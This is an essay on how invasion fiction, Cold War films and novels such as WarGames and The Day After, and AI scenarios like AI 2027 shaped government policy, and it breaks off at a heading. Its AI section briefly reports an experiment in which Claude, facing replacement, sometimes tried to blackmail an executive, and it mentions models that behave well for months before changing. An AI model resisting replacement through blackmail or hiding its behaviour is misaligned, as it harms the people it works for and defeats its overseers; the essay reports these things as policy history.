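When Britain went to war on 4 August 1914, its Expeditionary Force consisted of six infantry divisions and one cavalry division. The government sent the cavalry and four infantry divisions to France and kept the other two at home, so the British army fought its first major battle of the war, at Mons on 23 August, without a third of its regular infantry divisions. One of the two crossed in time to fight at Le Cateau on 26 August, and the other followed in September.

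Fear of a German landing explains much of the decision to keep two of the army's six divisions at home. An inquiry completed in spring 1914 had recommended holding two back, and the part-time Territorial soldiers meant to defend the country had only just begun to mobilise. Ministers also worried about disorder at home if the war threw people out of work. Churchill, speaking for the navy, had been willing to protect the country with all six divisions gone, but his colleagues were more cautious.

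The stories may have contributed to that caution. Roberts helped bring about the inquiry of 1907–08, which endorsed a strong home force, and the next inquiry turned this into a recommendation about two divisions. But the army and navy had argued about home defence since before *The Invasion of 1910*, and Jellicoe's landing had given ministers a new reason to worry. Ministers also had in mind a much smaller danger than the one in the fiction. The government sent most of its best troops to France in the first weeks of the war, which it would hardly have done if it had expected the invasion in Le Queux's serial.

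#### The route that got less attention

Britain made some preparations to protect its food supply. A royal commission studied the problem from 1903 to 1905 and relied mainly on the navy to keep imports coming, though it expected prices to rise. By 1914 the government had a plan to share the cost of insuring merchant ships, so that their owners would keep sending them to sea. The navy had also put guns on several dozen merchant ships.

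These measures were mainly meant to counter enemy cruisers and armed liners. The insurance also helped against submarines, because it made owners more willing to risk their ships. But the navy had no depth charges, no reliable way of finding a submarine under water, and no plan to gather ordinary merchant ships into convoys. "Danger!" appeared only weeks before the war, too late to change any of this.

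The invasion stories kept attention on the wrong threat. The Committee of Imperial Defence held three inquiries into a landing and gave far less attention to submarine attacks on trade. However, there is no good evidence that fear of invasion took money away from defence against submarines. The technology was immature, and Churchill would probably have dismissed Fisher's warning about submarines even without Le Queux's invasion stories.

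### People who already wanted the policy

Historians disagree about how much influence the genre had. Matin calls "The Battle of Dorking" extraordinarily influential, but also concedes that the effect of invasion stories on policy is largely a matter for speculation. Melby thinks many readers simply enjoyed the spectacle. Morrison sees an organised campaign by Le Queux, Roberts and Edmonds for military discipline and emergency powers. In *On Their Majesties’ Secret Service*, Laurie-Fletcher (2014) similarly argues that the right used the genre to attack the Liberals, with mixed results.

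These views can be reconciled, because people can organise a campaign without persuading many of the readers who enjoy it. Alfred Harmsworth, the future owner of the *Daily Mail*, came close to testing this in 1895, when he stood for Parliament as a Conservative in Portsmouth. He bought a local newspaper and, in the weeks before the vote, ran "The Siege of Portsmouth", a daily invasion serial full of local people and places. One front page showed the town hall exploding. Both Liberal MPs kept their seats, although the Conservatives and their allies won easily across the country. Harmsworth might have done worse without the serial, but it didn't frighten enough voters to win him a seat.

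Sales are also an unreliable guide to influence. Moran and Johnson say that *The Invasion of 1910* sold over a million copies as a book, but Melby traces that figure to Le Queux, who wrote it. According to Morrison, the serial added 80,000 to the *Daily Mail*'s circulation. Some of those readers may have been worried about Germany, but others may have wanted to see whether the invaders would reach their town.

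The main advocates generally wanted the policy before the story appeared. Chesney chose fiction to argue for army reform, Roberts was already campaigning for compulsory training, and Edmonds had been asking for a stronger counter-intelligence service before the *Weekly News* offered its prize. Fiction therefore probably did not give them their aims, but it could help them succeed. It helped Edmonds because readers' letters filled out a file that would otherwise have been nearly empty.

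He succeeded where Roberts failed partly because a bureau with a handful of staff was cheap and few voters would know it existed. Compulsory service would have taken every young man away from his work for training, and most Liberals hated the idea.

The other difference was whether anyone in government could check the story. The Admiralty had ships, charts and experts, and an interest in showing that the navy could stop an invasion. When Childers or Roberts described a landing, naval officers could explain what was wrong with it. Nobody had comparable knowledge of German spies. The Home Office and the Post Office advised moderation, but they couldn't prove that the network didn't exist. The subcommittee even cited the lack of any organisation for measuring German espionage as a reason for concern. That was a sensible argument for creating one, but it should have made the members less certain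 about what it would find.

Le Queux lost much of his influence after the police had dealt with him for a while. During the war he repeatedly reported German intruders at his house and demanded special protection. By March 1915 the head of the Metropolitan Police had decided that he was "not a person to be taken seriously".

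## Cold War novels and films in government decisions

Ronald Reagan is probably the easiest leader to study for the effects of catastrophe stories, because he watched films most weekends and kept a diary, and his staff logged his movements to the minute. With such records, it makes sense to call a link between a story and a decision documented if papers from the time or people who were there support it. The link is plausible if the timing fits but other causes could explain the decision, and a legend if the evidence is missing or contradicts it.

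### *WarGames* and the president's question

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for computer games dials into the main computer at NORAD, the missile warning command, and nearly starts World War III. The film opened on 3 June 1983. Reagan watched it at Camp David the next day, according to the White House's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983).

Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters, had arranged this. The Reagans had often come to his parents' dinner parties when he was a child. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he recalls seeing Nancy Reagan in a motorcade shortly before the film opened, signalling that he would call her, and phoning her office the next day.

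The following Wednesday, Reagan met congressional leaders to discuss nuclear arms talks. Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber warfare, that Reagan put down his notes, retold the plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him "the problem is much worse than you think".

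The log is evidence of the film and the meeting, but not of the conversation. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for that weekend covers his horse, a thunderstorm and a steak. On the day of the meeting, he wrote about lasers, the arms talks and a champion basketball team. He didn't mention the film in either entry. But the Cybersecurity Caucus' *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), which reprints a newspaper article by Kaplan, attributes the story to interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. That is enough to call Reagan's question documented, though Vessey's exact words may have been polished in the retelling.

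#### From the question to the directive

Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who dealt with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Kaplan writes that the question set off a series of memos, studies and working groups. They ended 15 months later with National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984.

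Official documents suggest that the directive had a less dramatic origin. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) includes an early draft of the directive and a covering note. According to the note, a White House aide had set up a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August 1983 and worked from a draft by the NSA. Neither the draft nor the note mentions *WarGames*. But the CIA official who wrote the note pointed out that adding computers "significantly changes the scope" of the old policy.

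These accounts are compatible. The administration would probably have rewritten Carter's policy anyway, since it was worried about Soviet eavesdropping on American communications. If the president had asked about computers less than twelve weeks earlier, that would help explain why they were added. So would the influence of the NSA, which had been running a computer security centre for the Pentagon since 1981. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives a technical reason for the change, that the distinction between telecommunications and computer systems was disappearing.

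It is plausible that the film led to the directive. The case is strong because the question came before the directive and went to the man who later drafted the policy. But the film may mainly have made the work faster and more ambitious. Congress was also moving in this direction. In April 1984, a House subcommittee called for better federal guidance on computer security, as the GAO, Congress's auditing office, later noted.

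#### What the film got wrong

The plot of *WarGames* requires a computer at NORAD that can launch missiles by itself. The real NORAD warned of attacks, while other commands controlled the bombers and missiles, and people had to carry out any order to launch. General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD, told the screenwriters he liked their message about keeping humans in control and slept well knowing he was in charge. An intruder could conceivably have caused a false warning, as a faulty chip did in 1980, but that is far less serious than starting a war.

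The teenager's method of breaking in was realistic. Lasker and his co-writer asked Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had helped design NORAD's software, whether a military computer would be closed to outside telephone lines. Ware said it was supposed to be, but that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends.

Ware had already warned in a 1967 paper that someone who broke into one part of a shared network could roam through the rest of it. The Pentagon was about to build such a network, the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The project's chief scientist begged not to have to make it secure. He said that would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles. In 1972, testers attacked a Defense Intelligence Agency computer system from a distant terminal and took control of it.

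Experts had already known about the weakness for 16 years, but the people they told had other priorities. Through the film, the warning reached somebody who could overrule them. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this "The WarGames Effect". Scientists advise film-makers partly in the hope that a frightening story will get a neglected problem taken seriously. That happened here, but it depended on a screenwriter who lived near RAND and knew the president's wife.

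It also helped that Latham answered a narrower question than the one the film raises. He only had to find out whether someone could break into sensitive military computers, not whether a break-in could start a war. The resulting policy dealt mainly with foreign spies, a less dramatic threat than the teenager in the film. A version of the directive in the CIA's files describes its purpose as defence against "the hostile intelligence threat".

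#### Objections to the directive

Latham's draft made the head of the NSA responsible for the security of the government's telecommunications and computers. Many people disliked this because the law barred the NSA from spying on Americans. The CIA official had called the agency's role "controversial" in September 1983. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, led the opposition in Congress. The NTISS's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), issued under the directive, extended protection beyond official secrets to the much vaguer category of "sensitive" information.

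Kaplan seems to overstate the reach of Latham's wording, at least in the draft of September 1983, when he writes that it would have put every computer in America, including private ones, under the NSA's gaze. That draft only encouraged private companies to protect their systems, and it gave the NSA no authority to inspect other departments' facilities without their approval. But the agency had a conflict of interest. According to Kaplan, its managers were reluctant to fix flaws in commercial products because the foreign governments they spied on used the same ones.

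*The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, was more favourable and called the directive a positive step. The GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) found that the directive already addressed much of the bill's purpose, so the argument was largely about who should do the work. Congress passed the Act in 1987, leaving the NSA in charge of classified systems and giving most other systems to the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. The directive's main committee did form, with a secretariat in NSA offices, although MEL Magazine claims that privacy concerns prevented it.

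*WarGames* may also have influenced the criminal law. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer interviewed by MEL Magazine, says that members of Congress watched clips from it at hearings on hacking and heard it described as a realistic picture of the threat. Congress passed the first federal provisions against hacking in 1984 and a broader law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in 1986. The film's place in the debate is documented, but its effect on the votes is only plausible. Congress also had a real case to consider, because in 1983 a group of young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Punishing hackers also does not stop an officer from leaving his connection open.

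Kaplan writes that computer security then disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years, and that officials in the Clinton administration were shocked to discover how vulnerable the country was.

### *The Day After* and arms control

Reagan watched the television film *The Day After* on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it was "powerfully done" and had left him greatly depressed. He concluded that the country must do everything it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war", which was already his policy. People who quote the diary entry often leave out this conclusion.

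Two days before the broadcast, Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda. He planned to "take it over" by having Shultz, his secretary of state, argue on ABC that it showed why the administration should carry on as before. That week, the United States began deploying new nuclear missiles in West Germany, as planned.

The case for the film's influence rests on what Reagan did later. In January 1984 he gave a noticeably friendlier speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated their countries' ground-launched medium-range missiles. A popular story says Reagan sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram giving the film some of the credit, but Meyer has said there was no such telegram.

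Reagan also had other reasons to worry about nuclear war. In 1982 he received a briefing on American war plans and took part in an exercise that simulated a nuclear attack. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, the briefing warned that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans if the country had no civil defence. NATO's Able Archer exercise, which may have frightened the Soviets, took place in November 1983, after Reagan saw the film and before it was broadcast. Documents published by the Archive show that Reagan later considered intelligence about the war scare, thought the Soviets might really be afraid of the United States, and wanted to discuss it with them face to face.

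His diary for 18 November is the best evidence on the order of events. In the entry where he dismisses the film as propaganda, he also describes talking with Shultz about opening new channels to Moscow. He thought the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to tell them the United States had no such intention. He then mentions a "most sobering" briefing that day on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack. He doesn't connect his wish to reassure the Soviets with the film, or with Able Archer, which had ended a week earlier.

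Reagan's diary doesn't rule out the possibility that *The Day After* influenced his arms control policy, because people don't always know what has influenced them. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched many films with Reagan, denies that it did. He told MEL Magazine that Reagan watched films for entertainment and had formed his views on nuclear weapons long before. Weinberg was a loyal aide, but the dates support his account. Reagan proposed eliminating medium-range missiles in November 1981, two years before the broadcast, and the treaty became possible only after Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Reagan's emotional reaction to the film is documented, but any effect on arms control is plausible and probably small.

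Two of the rival explanations, the 1982 exercise and Able Archer, were also scenarios. If vivid accounts of nuclear war did change Reagan's mind, those from his own military were at least as likely to have done so as the film on ABC.

### Two novels about a war NATO wins

General Hackett's *The Third World War* (1978) and Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* (1986) both made the case that NATO could hold off a Soviet attack without being the first to use nuclear weapons, if it had enough conventional troops, ships and aircraft.

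Reagan said that Hackett's book had influenced his thinking, which is good evidence that he took it seriously but doesn't link it to a particular decision. NATO governments had already agreed in the late 1970s, before the book came out, to aim for increases in defence spending of 3 percent a year after inflation. The book could plausibly have made this policy more popular, but that effect is hard to measure. It can't have given the army the idea of rebuilding, because General DePuy, one of Hackett's sources, was already doing that.

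In Clancy's novel, terrorists destroy a Soviet oil refinery. Moscow decides to seize oil in the Persian Gulf and attacks NATO first to stop it from interfering. NATO survives with the help of convoys from America, and a coup in Moscow ends the war before anyone uses a nuclear weapon.

Reagan telephoned the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, on 13 October 1986 and recommended the book. According to a British official's note of the call, released in 2015, Reagan thought it gave an excellent picture of Soviet intentions and strategy. He had just returned from a summit in Reykjavik, where he and Gorbachev had discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. Thatcher was alarmed, since NATO relied on those weapons to deter a larger Soviet army. A story in which NATO wins without them would have suited Reagan's argument. But he had wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons for years, and the note doesn't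 show that the novel affected what he offered at the summit.

Reagan's praise for the book is a little worrying even if it changed nothing. Clancy was a former insurance agent, and his collaborator, Larry Bond, was a former naval officer. They worked out some of the battles with a naval war game Bond had designed. A game like that can help show whether a group of bombers could get past a fleet's defences, but not what Soviet leaders want. When Reagan praised the book in 1986, he had just spent two days talking to the Soviet leader, who was looking for ways to spend less on his armed forces.

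### Mad generals and nuclear locks

Stories about unauthorised or accidental war were received differently, because the officials responsible for nuclear weapons publicly denied that such wars could happen. The film of *Fail-Safe* (1964) ends with a notice stating the position of the Defense Department and the Air Force that their safeguards prevent such events. *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), Stanley Kubrick's comedy based on *Red Alert*, opens with a similar notice about the Air Force. Daniel Ellsberg, who had studied nuclear command for the Pentagon, saw Kubrick's film with a Defense Department official. He recalled that they agreed afterwards it was essentially a documentary.

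Ellsberg was exaggerating, but he was partly right. President Eisenhower had secretly given some commanders permission to use nuclear weapons if the country was under attack and they couldn't reach him. The president's personal order was therefore not always necessary, though the permission didn't allow a general to start a war, as one does in *Red Alert*. The bombers also had no coded lock to stop an unauthorised attack, so preventing one depended on procedures and trustworthy crews.

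It is tempting to credit the stories with the locks that came later, but the dates mostly don't fit:

| Date | Story | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | *Red Alert* | Strategic Air Command's "fail-safe" recall procedure becomes public; a RAND study led by Fred Iklé examines accidental and unauthorised detonations |
| June 1962 | | President Kennedy orders coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe |
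| October 1962 | *Fail-Safe* (novel) | |
| June 1963 | | Washington and Moscow agree to set up a hotline |
| January 1964 | *Dr. Strangelove* | |
| Early 1970s | | Coded locks reach American bombers and long-range missiles |

Kennedy ordered America's first nuclear locks before *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove* came out, so the idea that they inspired the order is a legend. *Red Alert* was early enough, but the better-known cause is a 1960 tour of bases in Europe, where members of Congress found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft under very light guard. They worried that an ally or a rogue soldier might take one, which isn't the plot of *Red Alert*. Bombers got locks after all three stories, but so late that the stories are unlikely to have been the main reason.

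There is a stronger case that fiction influenced the creation of the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Thomas Schelling, who designed war games, admired the novel *Red Alert* and wrote about it in 1960. He later credited it with making officials more aware of the value of direct communication between the superpowers. The Cuban missile crisis mattered more, though. In October 1962, Washington took about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The novel plausibly contributed by getting people to think about the problem before the crisis made it urgent.

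### Checking the story before acting on it

| Story | Possible effect on policy | Grade | What officials did with the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | Directive on computer security | Plausible, after a documented question | Asked an expert |
| *The Day After* | Arms control | Plausible but weak | Prepared a public reply |
| *The Third World War* | Support for conventional forces | Plausible | Officers helped shape the draft |
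| *Red Storm Rising* | Position at Reykjavik | Plausible but weak | Reagan recommended it as a guide |
| *Red Alert* | Hotline | Plausible | Strategists discussed it |
| *Fail-Safe*, *Dr. Strangelove* | First nuclear locks | Legend | Denied that it could happen |

The remedies that held up best fixed weaknesses that could lead to disaster in several ways, so they were useful even if the story was wrong about how disaster would happen. A hotline helps in almost any crisis, not only one started by a rogue general, and closing an open telephone connection keeps out spies as well as schoolboys.

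Reagan asked whether the danger in *WarGames* was real before anyone wrote a policy, but he announced a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles before his advisers had worked out whether the goal was achievable. He made the announcement in March 1983, less than three months before he saw the film, and the programme became known as "Star Wars". The science fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle had promoted the idea. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* quotes a White House technical adviser who was stunned by the announcement and called it "content-free". The government spent billions of dollars and got very little that could intercept a missile. Niven and Pournelle's influence is plausible, but they were lobbying for a policy as well as writing fiction, and scientists and senators were lobbying for it too.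 Some people trace the idea to the Mars novels Reagan read as a boy, but that story is best treated as a legend.

Asking an expert isn't a complete safeguard, because experts can have their own interests. Latham, who had worked at the NSA, confirmed the danger and then drafted a directive that gave the NSA more power and made him chairman of the new committee. James Edmonds had a similar interest when he vouched for reports of German spies in 1909, but Latham's evidence was much better. A sceptic in 1983 could have asked for another test like the one in 1972, but nobody could check Edmonds's claims that way.

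## AI scenarios in politics and policy since 2025

The most senior official who has said he read an AI scenario is JD Vance, the American vice president. On 15 May 2025 *The New York Times* published Ross Douthat's podcast interview with Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*, titled *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Later that month Douthat interviewed Vance at the American embassy in Rome. Vance hadn't listened to the podcast, but said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on".

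Nearly all the public evidence about Vance and *AI 2027* comes from that conversation. Historians can trace the influence of *WarGames* from Camp David to the Pentagon because Reagan asked a general about it and officials wrote memos on his question. Nobody has published similar records for Vance.

### Vance on a pause

Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If the United States paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" If China did not, he said, Americans might end up enslaved to its AI.

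People who followed the scenario disagreed about whether Vance's reaction was a success. In *AI 2027*, racing ahead leads to the death of almost everyone, yet Vance's first thought about a pause was that China might win. Critics blamed the thriller plot, in which China steals the leading model, for drawing attention away from the message about safety. Defenders replied that Washington had been talking about beating China for years, so it was remarkable that a vice president didn't dismiss a pause outright. In *AI #117*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) took the hopeful view and treated Vance's answer as an opening offer to pause if a pause was necessary and China paused too.

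That is generous, since Vance made no such offer. But the critics also can't show that the scenario made him think of China. Douthat raised both the pause and the "arms race component" in his question, and nobody knows how Vance would have answered before he read *AI 2027*.

Vance expected AI to change jobs slowly, contrary to the scenario, and pointed out that cash machines hadn't put bank tellers out of work. He thought truck drivers might even get more sleep and higher wages. He worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots and about a world in which no bank account is secure. He also thought the American government was poorly equipped to give moral leadership on AI and hoped that Pope Leo would provide it.

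thezvi also names Ivanka Trump as a reader of Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", but she held no government post at the time.

### A clip from *The Matrix*

On 25 June 2025, twelve weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, a House committee on competition with China held a hearing on why American AI must lead. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of rogue machines (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, hearing transcript, 2025).

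He then drew two conclusions. The first was that China was making an all-out push to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), and "we cannot let this happen". The second was that nobody, American or Chinese, should release AGI until people knew it was safe, so he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require it to share human values and obey the law. The machines in *The Matrix* don't work for a foreign government, so the clip supports the second conclusion much better than the first.

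Nobody at the hearing mentioned *AI 2027*. The members who sounded most worried about AI itself were reacting to experiments. In one, Anthropic had its model Claude work as an assistant at an invented company and gave it emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to blackmail the executive. Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, asked whether he should be worried. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said no, because American companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for months and then change. He said he wasn't sure he felt much better after Clark told him that one could, and that such hidden behaviour was very hard to detect.

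These experiments also use fiction, since researchers invented the company, the emails and the affair. But the researchers didn't write Claude's response, so unlike a story about a blackmailing AI, the experiments show that a real model would blackmail someone under at least some conditions.

Fear didn't lead the members to one policy. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. He then said America had to win, and asked whether too much attention to safety would slow it down. Clark said it wouldn't, because seat belts and airbags had helped sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, said it absolutely could. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project and predicted that the first country to build superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century.

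Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, distinguished a commercial and military race against China, which he said America should win, from a race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". For the second race, he recommended classified tests of whether people could lose control of AI, and a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. When Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked him for a red line, Beall chose the point at which AI can build its own successors.

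That is also the turning point of *AI 2027*, and Torres's speech resembled "Situational Awareness". But these resemblances are poor evidence of influence, because people at AI companies had been making both arguments for years, and one of them was a witness at the hearing.

### Does a story about a race encourage racing?

A story about a race between the United States and China could be self-fulfilling. American officials might speed up AI development because they expect China to, and Chinese officials might respond by doing the same. Critics of *AI 2027* also object that in its hopeful ending, only the American AI ends up with the goals its makers intended, which could easily lead readers to equate safety with an American victory.

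Washington was worried about an AI race long before 2025. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the fear to 2017, when China's government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that the bill would let China take the lead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War".

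*AI 2027* therefore can't have started the story of an AI race with China, though it may have made it more vivid for some readers. "Situational Awareness" is more likely to have encouraged racing, because Aschenbrenner openly argued for it. He called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy to beat China, and soon afterwards launched a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. However, no published record connects his essay to a particular government decision.

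The race stories may also give officials a false picture of China. Transformer reports that China's main plan for AI doesn't mention superintelligence or even human-level AI, and concentrates on getting industries to use the technology. The government also hasn't made the concerted effort to centralise computing power that it makes in *AI 2027*. Chinese companies are still competing hard, and several of their leaders want to build human-level AI, so the race isn't imaginary. But an official who took the scenario as a description of Beijing's policy would overestimate the Chinese state's commitment to the race.

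Some evidence suggests that race language can make cooperation harder. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai when it came out, a Chinese participant said this made life very difficult for people in China who wanted safety rules. A government plan is much more likely to have this effect than a scenario on a website, although Chinese news outlets, forums and video makers did discuss *AI 2027*.

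The same story could push an official toward either racing or pausing, as an invented example shows. Suppose she puts the chance of disaster, whether from AI or from Chinese domination, at 30 percent if America and China both race, 5 percent if both pause and 40 percent if America pauses alone. Pausing is then safer if China has more than about a 29 percent chance of joining in. If a story convinces her that racing carries a 36 percent risk, pausing is safer as long as that chance is above about 11 percent. But if she also lowers her estimate of that chance to 10 percent because the story features Chinese spies, racing still looks slightly safer. She would learn more from a reliable way to check whether China had paused. If being able to check raised the chance of China joining in to 50 percent, the risk from pausing would fall to 22.5 percent.

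In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and write that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". The footnote addresses their motives, but a story can have effects its writers didn't want. Their comments on policy were also not entirely neutral about the race with China. In a post on the scenario's reception, they welcomed the Trump administration's move away from letting China have Nvidia's H20 chips as a sign that the administration could take good advice on AI. That doesn't contradict their warning, since a larger lead could give America time to slow down, but someone who only wants to win would accept the same advice.

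Their better reply is what they did next, which was to write a long scenario about how the two countries could stop racing.

### A scenario as a recommendation

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and three others, came out in July 2026. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. AI companies publish their research, so each government can see what the other country's companies are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they all move slowly towards superintelligence, which arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". By contrast, Aschenbrenner had wanted strict secrecy.

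The AI Futures Project presents this plan's adoption as a recommendation and its effects as predictions, so the second half of the story is a conditional forecast. If 2029 passes without a deal, *AI 2040* won't have been wrong in the way *AI 2027* would be if superintelligence arrived in 2045. But if governments made the deal and companies secretly broke it within a year, the prediction would have failed. The team also compares Plan A with four other possible US responses, and asks critics to judge it against real alternatives instead of a pleasant future without hard choices.

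Readers could dispute *AI 2027* by betting against it. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, agreed to pay $800 if *AI 2027* proved as accurate by April 2028 as Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, and to receive $100 if it didn't. The bet is good for him only if he is at least 89 percent sure that it won't. Other critics thought that tariffs would slow data centre construction, or that some part of AI research would be hard to speed up. These disagreements are mostly about what will happen.

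Axios listed obstacles to adopting the recommendations, including a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and an administration that had only just come around to AI safety. Kokotajlo answered that it is good to recommend the right thing even to an audience that probably won't listen. This is reasonable if a crisis might later make people listen, a hope Alexander borrowed from Milton Friedman, but less so if a weaker plan with a real chance of adoption would have done more good in the meantime.

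A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a more specific objection. The reader admired the scenario's detail but thought it took its politics for granted. It depends on American leaders seeing AI as a race to superintelligence and connecting it to relations with China, when most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. The reader also asked why the government in the story doesn't simply take over the AI companies. If voters become frightened, candidates will compete to offer drastic solutions, and the simplest one may win. Two months later, a senator proposed a solution that was simple, unlike Plan A.

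### Officials at the table

In spring 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues also invited people working on AI policy to play their tabletop exercise, and congressional staff have since taken part. The AI Futures Project says these exercises, along with conversations with policymakers and national security experts, helped inform *AI 2040*. Officials and people close to them have therefore influenced the scenario as well as been influenced by it.

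No public description of the AI games links them to a later bill, budget or order. Historians know that McGeorge Bundy played in the Pentagon's 1964 Vietnam game, what happened in it and what he recommended afterwards. A comparable account of the AI games would have to identify the players and compare their advice before and after playing. The games may well have taught congressional staff something useful, but the main evidence so far is what the team has said and how enthusiastic the players were.

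### September 2026

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

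Five days later Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. Ted Lieu promoted a bill he had introduced with Moran that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

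Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the speakers were to be the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

The reasons people gave at the time help to separate the effect of scenarios from that of other warnings:

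| Date in 2026 | Political step | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Sanders proposes to halt new data centres | Warnings from experts and industry leaders |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce the ban | Companies admit that they don't fully understand AI and are losing control of it |
| 8–11 September | Dozens of members call for action | Coxon's post and his colleagues' agreement |
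| 9 September | Sanders invites senators to a briefing | Coxon's post and AI's "extraordinary dangers" |
| 30 September | Kokotajlo asks senators for new rules | The Hugging Face attack and a statement by an OpenAI researcher |

Sen. Bernie Sanders wanted to slow AI before the security incidents became public. In March, his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* described the earlier bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". OpenAI didn't disclose its part in the Hugging Face attack until July. The first finding in the U.S. Senate's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) cites warnings of catastrophe from experts and industry leaders.

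The incidents help explain why he went further in September. The news site Common Dreams described the ban as a response to security failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Coxon's post came after the announcement, so it can't have prompted the ban, but it is the best explanation for why so many other members spoke up that week.

None of the reasons in the table is a scenario. The scenarios could still have had an indirect effect by influencing the experts and employees whose warnings Congress heard. The *AI 2027* team gave a talk at OpenAI in 2025, and Coxon had worked there before joining Anthropic. But his fears could also have come from what he saw while working at the two companies, and no evidence has emerged that they came from a scenario.

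The ban also differs greatly from *AI 2040*, which calls for superintelligence to arrive slowly and under supervision. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid it permanently. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion resembles the plot of a takeover story. The first is much broader because, read literally, it would cover systems that are only as good as people at many tasks, and a lawyer could argue that some companies already have such a system.

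One senior congressional Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually damage their own credibility. The same Democrat supported a special committee on AI, partly so that someone else's staff would have to learn about the subject.

### Kokotajlo's testimony

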